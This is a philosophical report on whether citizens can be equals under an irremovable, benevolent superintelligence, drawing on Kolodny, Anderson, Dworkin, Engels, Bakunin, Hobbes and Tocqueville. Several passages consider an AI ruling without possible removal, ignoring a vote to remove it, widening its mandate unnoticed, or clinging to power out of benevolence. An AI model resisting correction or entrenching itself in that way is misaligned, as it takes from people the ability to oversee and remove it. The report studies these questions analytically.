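# Whether people can be equals under a superintelligent AI that controls human affairs

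## What equality and control by an AI mean here

Egalitarianism is the school of political philosophy that treats equality as the chief value of a just political system. Egalitarians have always been concerned with inequality among human beings, such as between rich and poor or lord and servant. Until recently, they had little reason to consider a society in which everyone is equally wealthy and a superintelligence makes the decisions. A superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including politics and persuasion. Whether the people in such a society would be one another's equals depends on what equality is and how much the machine decides.

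To simplify the question, this report uses as its reference case an imagined society in which everyone has the same wealth and nobody has an employer. One superintelligence controls human affairs, meaning that it has the final say over production, law and force, whether or not it consults anyone. It is benevolent, in that it acts competently for people's good, and no one can remove it. People keep their private lives and choose their own friends, faith and pastimes. But some authority has to decide where private life ends, such as whether a neighbour may play the drums at midnight, and the AI decides that too.

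The case is puzzling because nobody in it is above anybody else, yet nobody decides anything beyond their own affairs. According to *The Pecking Order* (Wilson 2024), a review of Niko Kolodny's book of the same name, Kolodny takes a social hierarchy to consist in inequalities of power, authority or regard (favourable treatment such as respect and courtesy). Any two citizens in the reference case can be equal in all three. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson 1999), the article that set off much of the present debate, describes egalitarians as wanting to live in a democratic community, and democracy as collective self-determination through open discussion among equals. The citizens in the reference case can discuss as much as they like, but they don't decide anything collectively.

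### Four kinds of equality

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "equality", which people use for at least four things.

Equality of resources or welfare concerns what people have. It can exist without equality of power. The teachers at a school may all earn the same salary while the head decides who gets the worst classroom. People with equal resources can also have unequal welfare. If two sisters inherit equal sums, but one has a spinal injury and spends most of hers on care, she is left with a harder life. For this reason philosophers disagree about what a just society would equalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists resources, opportunities, welfare and capabilities (what a person is really able to do and be) among the candidates. The reference case settles whether people have equal wealth, but not whether they have equal welfare.

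*Power and Equality* (Viehoff 2019) defines equality of political power as an equal opportunity to influence the political decisions that apply to one's group. On a jury, for example, a banker and a cleaner have one vote each despite their very different savings. A juror who sleeps through the trial has as much power as one who argues, because both have the same opportunity to influence the verdict. The definition fits the reference case awkwardly, since people there are equal only in having no opportunity to influence collective decisions. It is far from obvious that this is what defenders of political equality wanted.

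Equality of social standing concerns how people treat and regard one another. Its signs are often small. *The Nature and Distinctiveness of Social Equality* (2015) gives the examples of calling everyone "Mr." or "Ms.", whatever their rank or education, and choosing friends by common tastes instead of social position. A family with every political right can still lack this standing if restaurants turn them away and landlords will not rent to them. Anderson calls that second-class citizenship and insists that full political rights do not cure it. People can also have equal standing when one has authority over the others. The captain of an amateur football team picks the side every Saturday, but the others do not regard him as a superior kind of person.

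Basic moral equality is the idea that everyone counts the same, whatever their talents or character. An emergency ward acts on this idea when it treats a judge and a shoplifter in order of the severity of their injuries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equal moral worth does not on its face conflict with radical inequality of income, welfare or social standing, and anyone who thinks it requires equality in these things needs to argue for that. Most political philosophers start from basic equality. A benevolent superintelligence could do the same, weighing every citizen's interests equally while giving none of them a vote.

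### Having the same and standing as equals

Anderson's article divided egalitarians over which of these is the point of equality. She criticised theories on which justice requires compensating people for bad luck, such as being born with few talents or falling ill. She classed them as distributive theories, on which two people are equal when they have equal amounts of some good, such as income, resources or opportunities for welfare. On her own relational theory, two people are equal when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions to the other by principles the other can accept, and when both take it for granted that they will consult and recognise each other. An equal in a discussion is entitled to take part and to have others listen and respond, without having to grovel first.

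Samuel Scheffler made a similar argument in 2003. *Moral equality and social hierarchy* (van Wietmarschen, 2024) quotes a passage in which he describes equality as a moral, social and political ideal. As a moral ideal, it means that people are of equal worth. As a social ideal, it means that a society is a cooperative arrangement among members with the same standing. As a political ideal, it means that citizens have claims on one another simply as citizens, without first having to establish how they came to need help.

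Relational egalitarians also care about distribution. Anderson grants that some patterns of distribution help to secure equal relationships, and may even form part of them, because a person who depends abjectly on another's property is at the owner's mercy. The reference case rules out that danger by stipulation. But Anderson also insists that a remedy must match the injustice, and that private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression. So if citizens are wronged by having no say, a larger and perfectly equal income will not right that wrong.

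It is much less clear that they suffer a wrong of this relational sort. Anderson defines oppression as something that some people do to others, and the ruler in the reference case is not a person, or not obviously one. Van Wietmarschen argues that a social hierarchy is a set of social norms that amount to valuing some members of a group more than others, and that a difference in power alone is not a hierarchy. He writes about human societies, but if his account were applied to the reference case, the AI's enormous power would not be enough to create a hierarchy. It would matter whether people came to defer to the AI and to think less of themselves or each other.

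Viehoff points out that relational egalitarians draw on two different pictures of equality. One is a society without castes, and the other is a good friendship or marriage, in which neither person always gets to choose where they go on holiday. He argues that equal status in the anti-caste sense is compatible with unequal power, as long as people justify that power in ways consistent with everyone's basic moral equality. Friendship does require equal power, but it is doubtful whether its norms apply to millions of strangers.

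The reference case has no castes, but it looks stranger if we model equality on friendship. Two friends might have a third party who always arranges their holidays, wisely and to their liking. Neither friend dominates the other, but they no longer choose their holidays together. In a later formulation quoted in *Democracy and Social Equality*, Scheffler presumes that each participant in an egalitarian relationship is equally entitled to take part in decisions made within it. This could mean only that neither friend may have a greater say than the other, a condition they meet, or it could also require that they actually make the decisions, which they don't. Whether people in the reference case can be equals on the friendship model depends on which reading we accept.

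### How much the AI decides

An AI can have different degrees of control over human affairs. Suppose a river town floods every few years and must decide whether to build a barrier. An AI adviser studies the river and recommends a site, but the council can ignore the recommendation. An executor of human decisions designs and builds the barrier after the council has voted for it and chosen the site and cost. A guardian with a limited mandate has final authority over flood defence under a law, and the people who passed the law can repeal it. A ruler that no one can remove decides about the barrier, the taxes that pay for it and everything else, and no vote can overturn its decisions.

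Knowing more than people do does not turn an AI from their adviser into their guardian. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) draws on David Estlund, who coined the phrase "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows better has a right to command. A patient may be foolish to refuse a good doctor's advice, but the doctor has no authority to operate without consent. An AI whose recommendations the council always follows is therefore still an adviser, so long as the council could decide otherwise and enforce its decision. If the council loses that power, the AI has the final say, even if it is still called an adviser.

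Central banks and courts are already guardians with limited mandates, since legislatures hand them monetary policy and constitutional questions. On the standard account, which Rost follows, this works because the legislature can monitor these bodies and take the power back. (Robert Dahl's better-known term "guardianship" is broader and covers any claim that a class with superior knowledge should govern.) Rost doubts that the comparison holds for a superintelligence, because it would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. By hypothesis, the machine would also do every other job better, so he expects constant pressure to widen its mandate, which might turn a guardian into a ruler without anyone voting for the change.

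Still, the two positions differ in principle, as Kolodny's work indicates. Most people live with some inequalities of power without resenting them, and Kolodny explains this by "tempering factors": an inequality is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is episodic, when people can escape it, or when it covers only a narrow range of matters. A guardian's authority over flood defence is narrow, while the ruler in the reference case has continuous, inescapable power over all matters.

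The dispute about equality mainly concerns AIs that act as guardians or as irremovable rulers. When an AI only advises people or carries out their decisions, people are still the ones deciding. Whether they are equals then depends on how they share power among themselves, which is an older question.

### Variations on the reference case

Altering one feature of the reference case at a time helps to show what an objection to it is really an objection to.

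Suppose that people can remove the AI, say by a majority vote, and that nothing else changes. Kolodny distinguishes control over who holds office from the ability to overrule officials' decisions and the ability to give officials directions that they follow, and he thinks a people needs some of each. The power to remove the AI gives citizens the first kind of control, but it need not give them any control over what the AI does while in office. The vote would also achieve little unless the AI complied with it. AI researchers call a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by people "corrigibility", and a constitution cannot create that disposition just by requiring it.

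The AI might instead obey a few people who are no richer than anyone else and live in the same sort of flat. Kolodny's definition of hierarchy applies directly to this case, because some human beings would have power and authority over all the others. The case therefore tests the view that equal wealth is sufficient for equality.

In the last variation, the AI has welfare, meaning that its existence can go well or badly for it. The AI would then have a stake, as citizens do, in how it divides resources. It might also have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake, and possibly for more than a human's.

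### Superintelligence in late 2026

Researchers have no agreed threshold for superintelligence, as NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* notes in its report on a talk by Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Turner called the abilities of AI systems "spiky". He considers them already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics, but still lacking in aspects of common sense. A system could settle old conjectures and still be unfit to run a town, so the definition must include breadth of ability.

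No AI system controls human affairs today. Even the alarmed forecasters quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describe a takeover as a future event. Forecasts of when a system could be capable of such control differ widely. According to Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli thinks this unlikely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed and 12.7% said that it might take more than 25 years. These figures concern ability, and an able system would still have to be given the power to govern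 or seize it.

### Four answers

Some people would say that the citizens of the reference case are equals because economic hierarchy, the ranking of people by wealth, ownership and command over the work of others, has ended. Others would say they are equals because they all live under the same ruler on the same terms, so none of them ranks above another. Critics of domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control, disagree with both views. They hold that even a benevolent AI would be a master and its subjects less than equal citizens. A more hopeful view is that an authority wiser than any human government could secure equality by preventing people from oppressing one another.

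## The view that ending economic hierarchy is enough

Many socialists have thought that some people rank above others because they own what the others need to live. If they are right, unequal political power comes from unequal property and disappears with it. Nobody in the reference case owns more than anyone else, so its citizens would be equals, whoever or whatever managed the economy. Some liberals come close to the same conclusion for a different reason. They think that equality gives people with fair shares of resources no further claim to an equal share of political power.

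### Class and the administration of things

Friedrich Engels gave the best-known version of the socialist argument in *Anti-Dühring* (1877). In the Middle Ages, he writes, a craftsman usually owned his tools, so he also owned what he made with them. In a factory, a piece of cloth passed through the hands of many workers and none of them could call it their own product, but the factory's owner took it as if he had made it himself. People without land or machines had to sell their labour to people who had them. Class in capitalist society therefore depends on who owns the means of production, such as land, machines and factories.

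Engels regards the state as the organisation an exploiting class uses to keep the exploited in their place. Slave-owning citizens ran it in antiquity, feudal lords in the Middle Ages and the bourgeoisie in his own time. He argues that if society as a whole took over the means of production, there would be no class left to hold down. The state would become unnecessary in one field after another, until "the administration of things" replaced the government of persons. People would still have to schedule trains, for example, but they would not need police to protect a railway owner's claim to the fares.

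Marx's *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, a notebook from 1874–75 published in 1926, applies the same idea to elections. Mikhail Bakunin, a Russian anarchist, had predicted that workers who won office would soon look down on other workers. Marx replied that the character of an election depends on the voters' economic situation, and that once classes are gone, sharing out public functions becomes "a business matter, that gives no one domination". He thought Bakunin would have given up his fears if he had known anything about a manager's position in a workers' cooperative factory. However, the members of a cooperative can usually dismiss their manager, whereas nobody can dismiss the AI in the reference case.

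### A planning AI as administrator

A superintelligence seems like the ideal administrator for a classless society. Engels blamed the economic crises of his day partly on producers not knowing how much of their product was coming to market or how much of it people would want. As a result, factories stood idle while people went without. A planner who knew everyone's needs and every factory's capacity could avoid this. A superintelligence could, by hypothesis, collect and process far more of this information than any ministry. It would also own no shares in the factories and have no relatives to favor when appointing managers.

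The AI might even remove what Engels considered the original cause of class. He argued that as long as labour yields little more than people need to survive, almost everyone has to work all day. A small group is freed from this work to manage society's general affairs, such as law, science and the direction of labour, and it uses that position to exploit everyone else. In the reference case, the AI manages these affairs, so no human group has to specialise in them. If machines also do the heavy work, nobody has to labour all day.

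But the AI then holds the position from which, by Engels's own account, ruling classes have grown. He also expected the producers in a classless society to plan and run the economy together themselves, and thought this would make them masters of their own social organisation. In the reference case the economy is planned, but people do not have this mastery. A defender could reply that Engels is describing freedom here (he calls the change a leap into "the kingdom of freedom"), and that people might all be unfree and still be equals. This reply preserves the claim about equality, but it gives up much of what Engels wanted from a classless society.

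### Fair shares and the vote

The liberal version of the argument comes from Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher. He set out his theory of equality of resources in 1981 and turned to political equality in 1987, in the fourth essay in the same series. According to Josse's *Dworkin and Political Equality*, Dworkin starts from the principle that a state must treat all its citizens with equal concern. This principle could require fair procedures or fair outcomes, and Dworkin mainly emphasizes outcomes.

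Dworkin argues, as Man-kong Li reports in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, that a just distribution of resources already shows equal respect for people's moral agency, because it lets each of them lead their own life with a fair share. So, on his view, once people have their fair shares, equality gives them no further claim to equal political power. He thinks the best form of democracy is the one most likely to produce egalitarian decisions. An AI that reliably made such decisions would seem better by this standard than a parliament that did not.

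Dworkin considers two things that equal political power might mean and finds fault with both. Political impact is the difference that a person can make alone, for instance by voting. If equality required only equal impact, there would be nothing unequal about a country where a millionaire and a bus driver have one vote each and the millionaire owns the newspapers. Political influence includes the power to get other people to vote as one does. To equalise it, the state would have to stop people from spending their fair shares on politics. Of two neighbours with the same savings, one could buy a sailing boat while the law forbade the other to pay for a campaign, and Dworkin considers that inegalitarian. (He applies both ideas horizontally, among citizens, and vertically, between citizens and officials.)

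Dworkin still supports one person, one vote, but mainly for what it symbolises. Historically, people have come to see the equal vote as a declaration that all citizens have equal standing. In a society where nobody saw it that way, equal standing would not require an equal vote. The citizens of the reference case might well live in such a society a few generations after the last election. Dworkin did not recommend this, and Li notes that he also valued political participation as an exercise of people's agency. But if people lose this exercise of agency when an AI takes over, that is not a loss of equality on his principles.

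Li objects that symbolism is not enough to justify the equal vote. If the vote's symbolic value gives us no moral reason to support it, then the Levellers and the Chartists, who fought for a wider suffrage in England, had no sound moral case, which Li finds absurd. If it does give us a reason, something has to explain why. Li argues that mere convention cannot explain it. Convention is why people wear black to funerals, and red would do just as well if everyone agreed on it. But votes determine laws that the state enforces, and people who have to live under those laws can ask for a better reason than "because people feel like it." Li thinks the best explanation is that citizens have equal moral standing because they can all deliberate about right and wrong. If so, anyone who supports the equal vote must admit that equal standing requires more than a fair distribution.

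This is a good argument against people who want to keep the vote. Someone willing to take the vote away from everyone can avoid the argument, and in the reference case nobody votes on collective decisions. Li adds that a citizen with a smaller say, like a friend whose wishes always count for less, will come to feel like a subordinate, but no citizen in the reference case has a smaller say than another. Li also claims that people want to achieve their common goals themselves, as a collective, rather than have someone else achieve them. An AI that makes every collective decision frustrates that wish, but it frustrates everyone's equally, so Li's opponents can say that people have lost something other than equality.

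### The Culture

The novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks most fully depict a rich, classless society with superintelligent machines. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks describes this society, the Culture, as a civilisation of thirty trillion people scattered through the galaxy. Vast AIs called Minds run its starships and many of its artificial worlds. Nobody exploits anybody. Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, sparing conscious machines from it, and human work is hard to distinguish from a hobby. The Culture has no laws, but people with bad manners stop getting invitations to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for life to prevent another killing.

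Banks imagines how equality between the sexes could maintain itself without legislation. People in the Culture can change sex over about a year. If society treated one sex better, more and more people would change to it, and Banks presumes that pressure would build until the sexes were equal. This mechanism applies only to positions that people can leave, so it would do little about the gap between people and Minds unless becoming a Mind were as easy as changing sex.

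Banks does not think that a planned economy is enough by itself either. He believes that planning can be more productive than the market, and morally better, but only if the mass of citizens take a continual and decisive part in setting the goals and designing the plans. He says that real planned economies always failed to meet this condition. In the Culture, anyone may propose a referendum on anything, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. A supervisory machine usually carries out the decision, while humans serve on a rota as little more than liaison officers.

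Life aboard the starships is much closer to the reference case. The ships do not need a crew, and Banks describes the status of their human inhabitants as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". When they suggest a detour to watch a supernova, even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen". These people have everything they need, and none of them is richer than the others, but the ship decides whether they see the supernova. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as governing the worlds where the Culture's people live, which suggests that the referendums may matter less than Banks's notes imply.

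Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about superintelligence, complains instead in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) that the Minds have usurped the role of main character. He compares the Culture's people to the children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who go to war against the White Witch although the lion Aslan does not need them and defeats her himself. People in the Culture play extremely complicated games with no lasting consequences, and when they want something, they ask a Mind for it. Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would not prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around.

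Banks saw part of the difficulty. He writes that people hate to feel useless, and that the Culture's humans need the good works of Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, to feel useful vicariously. Yudkowsky thinks this does not help, because the Minds could do the good works faster and better. A commenter on his post defended the Minds on other grounds, arguing that there will always be people who want to overturn a good society for their own glory, and that humanity needs something like the Minds to protect it from them.

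Yudkowsky's complaint is about what people do with their lives more than how they rank. Aslan's victory in Narnia does not make any of the four children superior to the others. But the complaint is awkward for anyone who relies on Engels, who promised that people in a classless society would at last make their own history.

### Flooding a valley

Some of the decisions left over after the end of class may not be technical, though Engels's talk of administering things suggests that they are. Suppose a city of 600,000 people needs more electricity, and the AI could supply it by damming a river and flooding a valley where 900 people live. Everyone in the city and the valley has the same wealth, and nobody will profit from the dam.

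Some of the questions are technical, such as how thick the dam wall must be and how much power the turbines would generate. But the villagers would lose their homes, their orchards and the churchyard where they buried their parents. The AI can replace the homes and orchards but not the churchyard, so it has to decide how much heat and light for the city would justify flooding it.

Knowing what everybody wants would not settle what the AI should do, though a defender might say it would. Equal wealth does help, because what people would pay becomes a better guide to how much they care when the rich can no longer outbid poor people who have greater needs. But suppose that each city resident would give up 10 credits to have the dam, and that each villager would want 5,000 credits before accepting it. The gains add up to 6 million credits and the losses to 4.5 million, so a planner who goes by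 the total will build the dam. A planner who thinks it wrong to impose heavy losses on a few people for small gains to many will not build it, even if the two planners agree about every fact, including what everybody wants.

The AI could compensate the villagers by taking 7.50 credits from each city resident and giving each villager 5,000. Nobody would be worse off by their own estimate, but the villagers would then be richer than everyone else. If the AI pays them nothing, wealth stays equal but they bear the loss. Some villagers may also say that no sum could make up for the churchyard. The AI would then have to decide whether they can veto the dam.

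Marx wrote that under collective ownership the "real will of the cooperative" would replace the so-called will of the people. But in this example the city and the valley want different things, and neither has a better claim to speak for the cooperative. Ending class is an improvement, because no shareholder can push for the dam in order to get richer. Someone still has to settle the conflict between the people who want the electricity and the people who want the valley, because that conflict has nothing to do with class.

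### Authority after class

Even after economic hierarchy ends, someone has to order villagers out before a flood, and Engels would have agreed. His *On Authority* (1872) attacks anarchists who hoped to do without authority, which he defines as the imposition of another's will on ours. He imagines workers who have got rid of the capitalists and own a cotton mill together. The cotton has to go through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, so everyone has to keep the same hours. Questions about materials and methods come up constantly, and a delegate or a majority vote has to settle them. Either way, some workers will have to do what they did not choose. He adds that on a ship in danger, everyone's life may depend on instant obedience to one person.

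Engels concludes that authority will outlast class but lose its political character. Public functions will become "simple administrative functions of watching over the true interests of society". Administrators will still give orders, but this will not place them above anyone, because the work requires the orders and no class profits from them. Engels remarks that the steam engine fixes a mill's hours more despotically than small capitalists ever did, yet a steam engine is not a ruling class. Perhaps the AI would not be one either, but unlike a steam engine it would choose between people's aims. The workers in Engels's mill agree on their hours and then vote or appoint delegates to decide the rest, whereas in the reference case the AI would make those decisions too.

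*The Problems With On Authority*, a modern anarchist reply to Engels, objects that he treats organisation as authoritarian by nature and never engages with anarchists' reasons for disagreeing. Bakunin had already explained in *What is Authority* (1870) how he could follow experts without obeying them. He defers to the cobbler about boots and to the engineer about canals, but he consults several experts, compares their opinions and lets none of them impose on him. By his standard, an engineer may advise the villagers on what a dam would do but may not order them to leave.

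In the same text Bakunin imagines an academy of eminent scientists who love only the truth and whose laws agree perfectly with the latest discoveries. He calls government by such an academy a monstrosity. He argues that science is always incomplete, so forcing life to conform to it would mutilate life. People who obeyed laws they did not understand, merely because they revered science, would be a society of brutes. He also expects privilege to corrupt the scientists, who would soon lose interest in science and devote themselves to staying in power by making everyone else more stupid and more in need of direction.

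A superintelligence would know much more than any academy. This weakens the objection that science is incomplete but does not remove it, because the AI could not learn how to weigh the churchyard against the city from further discoveries about rivers or electricity. Bakunin also considered a "universal man" who had mastered all the sciences and every branch of social life. He thought that no such man could exist, but that if one did, and tried to use his knowledge to impose his authority, society should drive him out, since he would reduce everyone else to slavery and imbecility. Bakunin supported this prediction with little more than a remark about Paraguay under the Jesuits. If he was right, a wiser ruler would be more dangerous, because people would have less reason to think for themselves.

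Bakunin made the same charge against the Marxists in the passages that Marx copied into his notebook. He wrote that under a government of educated socialists, the people would be free of the cares of government and "shut up in the stable of the governed". Marx answered that workers would rule as a class only until they had destroyed the economic basis of class, and that nobody would dominate anybody after that.

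### The Soviet evidence

The Soviet Union came close to testing this view. It abolished most private ownership of the means of production, and measured incomes did become far more equal. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, estimate that the top 1% of Russians received a little under 20% of national income in 1905 and about 4–5% in the Soviet period. The share of the top 10% fell from nearly half to roughly a quarter or less.

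Rank and privilege still persisted. The three economists caution that figures for money income miss part of Soviet inequality, because some people had privileged access to shops, services and holiday resorts. Milovan Djilas, a former vice-president of communist Yugoslavia, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that the party bureaucracy had itself become a class. Although no official owned a factory, the officials together decided how to use the nationalised factories and what to do with the proceeds, which Djilas thought amounted to ownership. Their comforts, such as the best housing and exclusive rest homes, came with their positions.

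A Marxist can object that the Soviet Union was not a fair test. Engels thought that classes would disappear only when production could give everyone a full life, and Soviet citizens were short of housing and consumer goods to the end. If officials grabbed privileges because there was not enough for everyone, an economy run by a superintelligence might not have the problem. This objection has some force, but scarcity of goods probably doesn't explain everything. Even in a rich society, only a few people can be in charge, and some people want to be. The Soviet record is strong evidence that abolishing private ownership is not enough to make people equals, though it is weaker evidence about a society that is also rich.

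A better reply from defenders of a planning AI is that it seeks no privileges for itself. The officials Djilas described wanted villas, and Bakunin expected privilege to corrupt his scientists. An AI with no such desires would not want a villa, and it would have no children to pass advantages on to. This answers the charge that privilege corrupts, if the AI really has no such desires and no human officials come between it and everyone else. The engineers who maintained it, or the clerks who passed on its decisions, could become a new class. The reference case assumes there are no such people, but a real society would have to find a way to exclude them.

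A ruler can also cling to power without wanting luxury. Bakunin thought that every established power tries to perpetuate itself, and an AI might do so out of benevolence if it judged that people would be worse off without it. Djilas objected not only to officials' privileges but also to their control of property that supposedly belonged to everyone. An AI would control such property just as completely, even if it enjoyed none of it. Even if equal shares lasted, the villagers and the city residents would each own an equal share of a valley that only the AI could decide to flood, so it is unclear what their ownership would amount to.

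## The view that people ruled alike remain equals

If the AI floods the valley, the villagers lose their homes, but neither they nor the city residents had any say in the decision. Some political thinkers have concluded that a single ruler makes all subjects equal, because nobody else has significant power. This view depends on who, if anyone, acts as an intermediary between the ruler and everyone else, not on how the economy works.

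### One master and many servants

In "Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes compares subjects in the presence of their sovereign to servants in the presence of their master, who are "equall, and without any honour at all". He writes that some subjects shine more than others when the sovereign is out of sight, but in the sovereign's presence they shine no more than stars beside the sun.

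Hobbes's sovereign has much in common with the AI in the reference case. He has the final say over law, property, war and which doctrines people may teach. His subjects cannot lawfully remove him. They made their covenant with one another, not with him, so he has no promise to break. Hobbes expects them to complain, but he thinks the worst any government does to its people is hardly noticeable next to a civil war.

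The stars in Hobbes's comparison still differ in brightness. An earl and a ploughman may be equally insignificant beside the king, but the ploughman has to take off his hat to the earl when they meet on the road. Hobbes even wants the sovereign to create such differences by handing out titles and deciding what signs of respect people must show each other. He thinks that people quarrel over how highly others value them, and that these quarrels end in war unless someone sets a public standard of worth. A common ruler therefore makes people equals only if that ruler chooses to treat them alike.

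In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville describes how the people of a country could all be equals except for one man, "the master of all without distinction", who chooses his agents from among them without favouring any group. He regards this as a real but incomplete kind of equality, since complete equality would require everyone to have an equal part in government. He thinks that absolute kings did more than anyone else to level ranks in continental Europe. He also thinks that democratic peoples want equality so badly that they will accept it in slavery if they cannot have it in freedom. In his view, they will put up with poverty and servitude, but not with an aristocracy. If he is right, people who would never accept rule by a neighbour might accept rule by an AI.

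At the end of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1754), Rousseau also describes a despot's subjects as equals, but he does so to condemn despotism. He describes inequality as growing in three stages. Law and property divided the rich from the poor, magistrates divided the powerful from the weak, and arbitrary power finally divided masters from slaves. Rousseau considers this last stage the most unequal, even though private persons become equal again in it "because they are nothing".

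Part of Rousseau's complaint is that a despot has no restraint except his passions, which does not apply to a benevolent AI. Another part of his account supports the view that people ruled alike remain equals. He argues that no magistrate can seize power without giving rank to the people who help him, and that people submit to those above them because they hope to command those below. An AI that needed no colonels or tax collectors would not have to give them rank in return for loyalty. Its subjects might therefore be truly equal, as the subjects of human despots probably never have been.

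Tocqueville's own warning is harder to set aside, because it concerns a ruler who means well. Later in the same work, he imagines an "immense and tutelary power", absolute but mild, above a crowd of equal and similar people. It provides for their needs, directs their industry, divides their inheritances and keeps them in perpetual childhood. He thinks no Roman emperor could have ruled this way, because the emperors lacked the information and the administration, and unequal ranks stood in their way. None of these obstacles would hinder a superintelligence in a society of equals. He considers this despotism worst when the ruler answers to nobody, since people who elect their guardian can at least imagine they are obeying themselves.

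The warning is about equality as well as freedom, because Tocqueville expects these people to be strangers to one another. He writes that a despot easily forgives his subjects for not loving him, as long as they do not love each other. Shared business brings people together. A man who hears of a plan to run a road across the end of his estate sees at once that public affairs concern him, and he finds that he needs his neighbours' support and must sometimes give them his. In the reference case the AI plans the road, perhaps better than the neighbours would have, and they have no reason to discuss it. They do not look down on each other, but they may barely know each other. Relational equality was supposed to be about how people treat one another, and these people have little to do with each other.

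### Equal power, all of it zero

In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), Ronald Dworkin distinguishes two ways political power can be equal. It is horizontally equal when private citizens have as much of it as each other, and vertically equal when they have as much as individual officials. He observes that citizens of totalitarian dictatorships do have equal political power, since each has "none", and that one-party states are usually scrupulous about giving each citizen exactly one vote for the party. He concludes that horizontal equality is not nearly enough for democracy, but he does not deny that such citizens have it.

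Vertical equality seems too demanding a standard. No ordinary American has as much power over national affairs as a junior congressman, and none could unless representative government ended. So anyone who thinks political equality means equal power apparently must either require only horizontal equality, which a tyranny can satisfy, or also require vertical equality, which no representative democracy can satisfy.

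Dworkin describes a sense in which an official could have no more influence than her constituents. Suppose that a senator votes for a tax cut when, and only when, she believes that most of her constituents want one. Her own opinion then affects her vote no more than any constituent's does. But Dworkin does not want officials to behave like this on questions such as capital punishment, where the number of people who hold an opinion is no evidence that it is right. He rejects equal power as an ideal altogether. Josse disagrees, arguing that equality of impact, meaning the difference each person can make alone, is necessary for political equality and desirable on both dimensions.

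The reference case looks like an extreme failure by Josse's standard, since the AI has all the impact and everyone else has none. But the vertical comparison was designed for officials, who are people. A bus driver can reasonably ask why a president, who is no better than she is, should decide so much more than she does. It is less clear that she can reasonably ask this about a machine, and the most developed recent theory of hierarchy implies that the gap between them is not a hierarchy.

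### Kolodny's theory of hierarchy

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that familiar political ideas rest on a concern to avoid standing below anyone else. He reaches this conclusion by elimination. People have claims on others to improve their situation, at least when this would not burden the others too much, and claims not to suffer invasions of their bodies and perhaps their property. A state could satisfy all these claims, keeping everyone healthy and well fed and using force only to stop wrongdoers. Most political philosophers think such a state would still need some special justification, and Kolodny thinks this would be true even if it never used force. According to him, the remaining complaint is that some people stand above the rest. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, quotes his remark that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away,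 other people".

For Kolodny, three inequalities make up a hierarchy: those of power, authority and regard. Inequality of power takes two forms. The first is one person's power over another, such as a master's over his bondsman. The second is having more power over other people than someone else has, as a member of a higher caste does compared with a member of a lower one, even if he has no power over that particular person. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that Kolodny uses "authority" to mean power that has become routine because people are in the habit of complying.

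People with equal power can still be regarded unequally. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a country that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on Black people, although the two punishments deter attackers equally well. The difference doesn't make Black people less safe or less powerful, but the law ranks them below white people.

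Kolodny thinks an inequality is tempered if it is brief, narrow or escapable, and also if the same two people meet as equals in some other recognised relationship. For example, a surgeon may give a nurse orders all day and then sit beside him on a jury where each has one vote. The state needs other remedies, because people are always under its authority and cannot easily leave. Kolodny asks that impersonal reasons justify each public office, and that officials have no more discretion than those reasons require. A clerk who issues driving licences should have to give one to everybody who passes the test, including people he dislikes.

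Kolodny's most important remedy for political power is equal influence. Each person subject to the state should have as much opportunity as any other individual for informed and autonomous influence over how it uses its power. This relies on a principle that Sharp reports under the name "supersession", which holds that if one body controls how another uses its power over someone, that person is subordinate to the controlling body. So if the people as a whole control the officials, and each citizen has equal influence within that whole, the officials are not really anyone's superiors. This is why Kolodny requires popular control. In an election, a party's platform can serve as the people's directions to its officials.

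A single vote to install the AI would not be enough. Sharp points out that a bondsman who chooses his next master together with a million other bondsmen is still a bondsman, and he reads Kolodny as requiring regular elections for this reason. Kolodny allows that an official who follows her own judgement might be doing the people's will if voters clearly elected her to do that, but he finds this unrealistic for politicians. It might be more realistic for an AI that people chose because it was wiser than they were, but they would have to be able to choose differently next time, and in the reference case they cannot.

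A human being in the AI's position would therefore fail nearly all of Kolodny's tests. However, he restricts inferiority to relations between natural individuals. If the AI is not a natural individual and no person directs it, then no one in the reference case stands above anyone else. Taken literally, the citizens even have equal influence, since each has as much opportunity for influence as any other individual. This would not be true under a dictator, who is also an individual and has more opportunity for influence than the citizens do.

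Kolodny does not discuss superintelligence, so this conclusion extends his theory, but his 2025 replies to critics come close to it. One critic objected that he neglects the material and symbolic frameworks that shape people's relationships. He answers that his theory covers two such cases. In the first, some people have more opportunity than others to influence the frameworks. In the second, everyone is equally powerless over the frameworks, but they still give some people more power, authority or unmerited regard than others. Neither has to be true in the reference case. The second would become true if the AI began, say, to answer complaints from the city before those from the valley because it held villagers in lower regard.

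### Why only natural persons?

The view that people ruled alike remain equals depends on whether Kolodny has a reason to hold that people can be inferior only to other natural persons, or whether he limits inferiority this way only because every ruler so far has been human.

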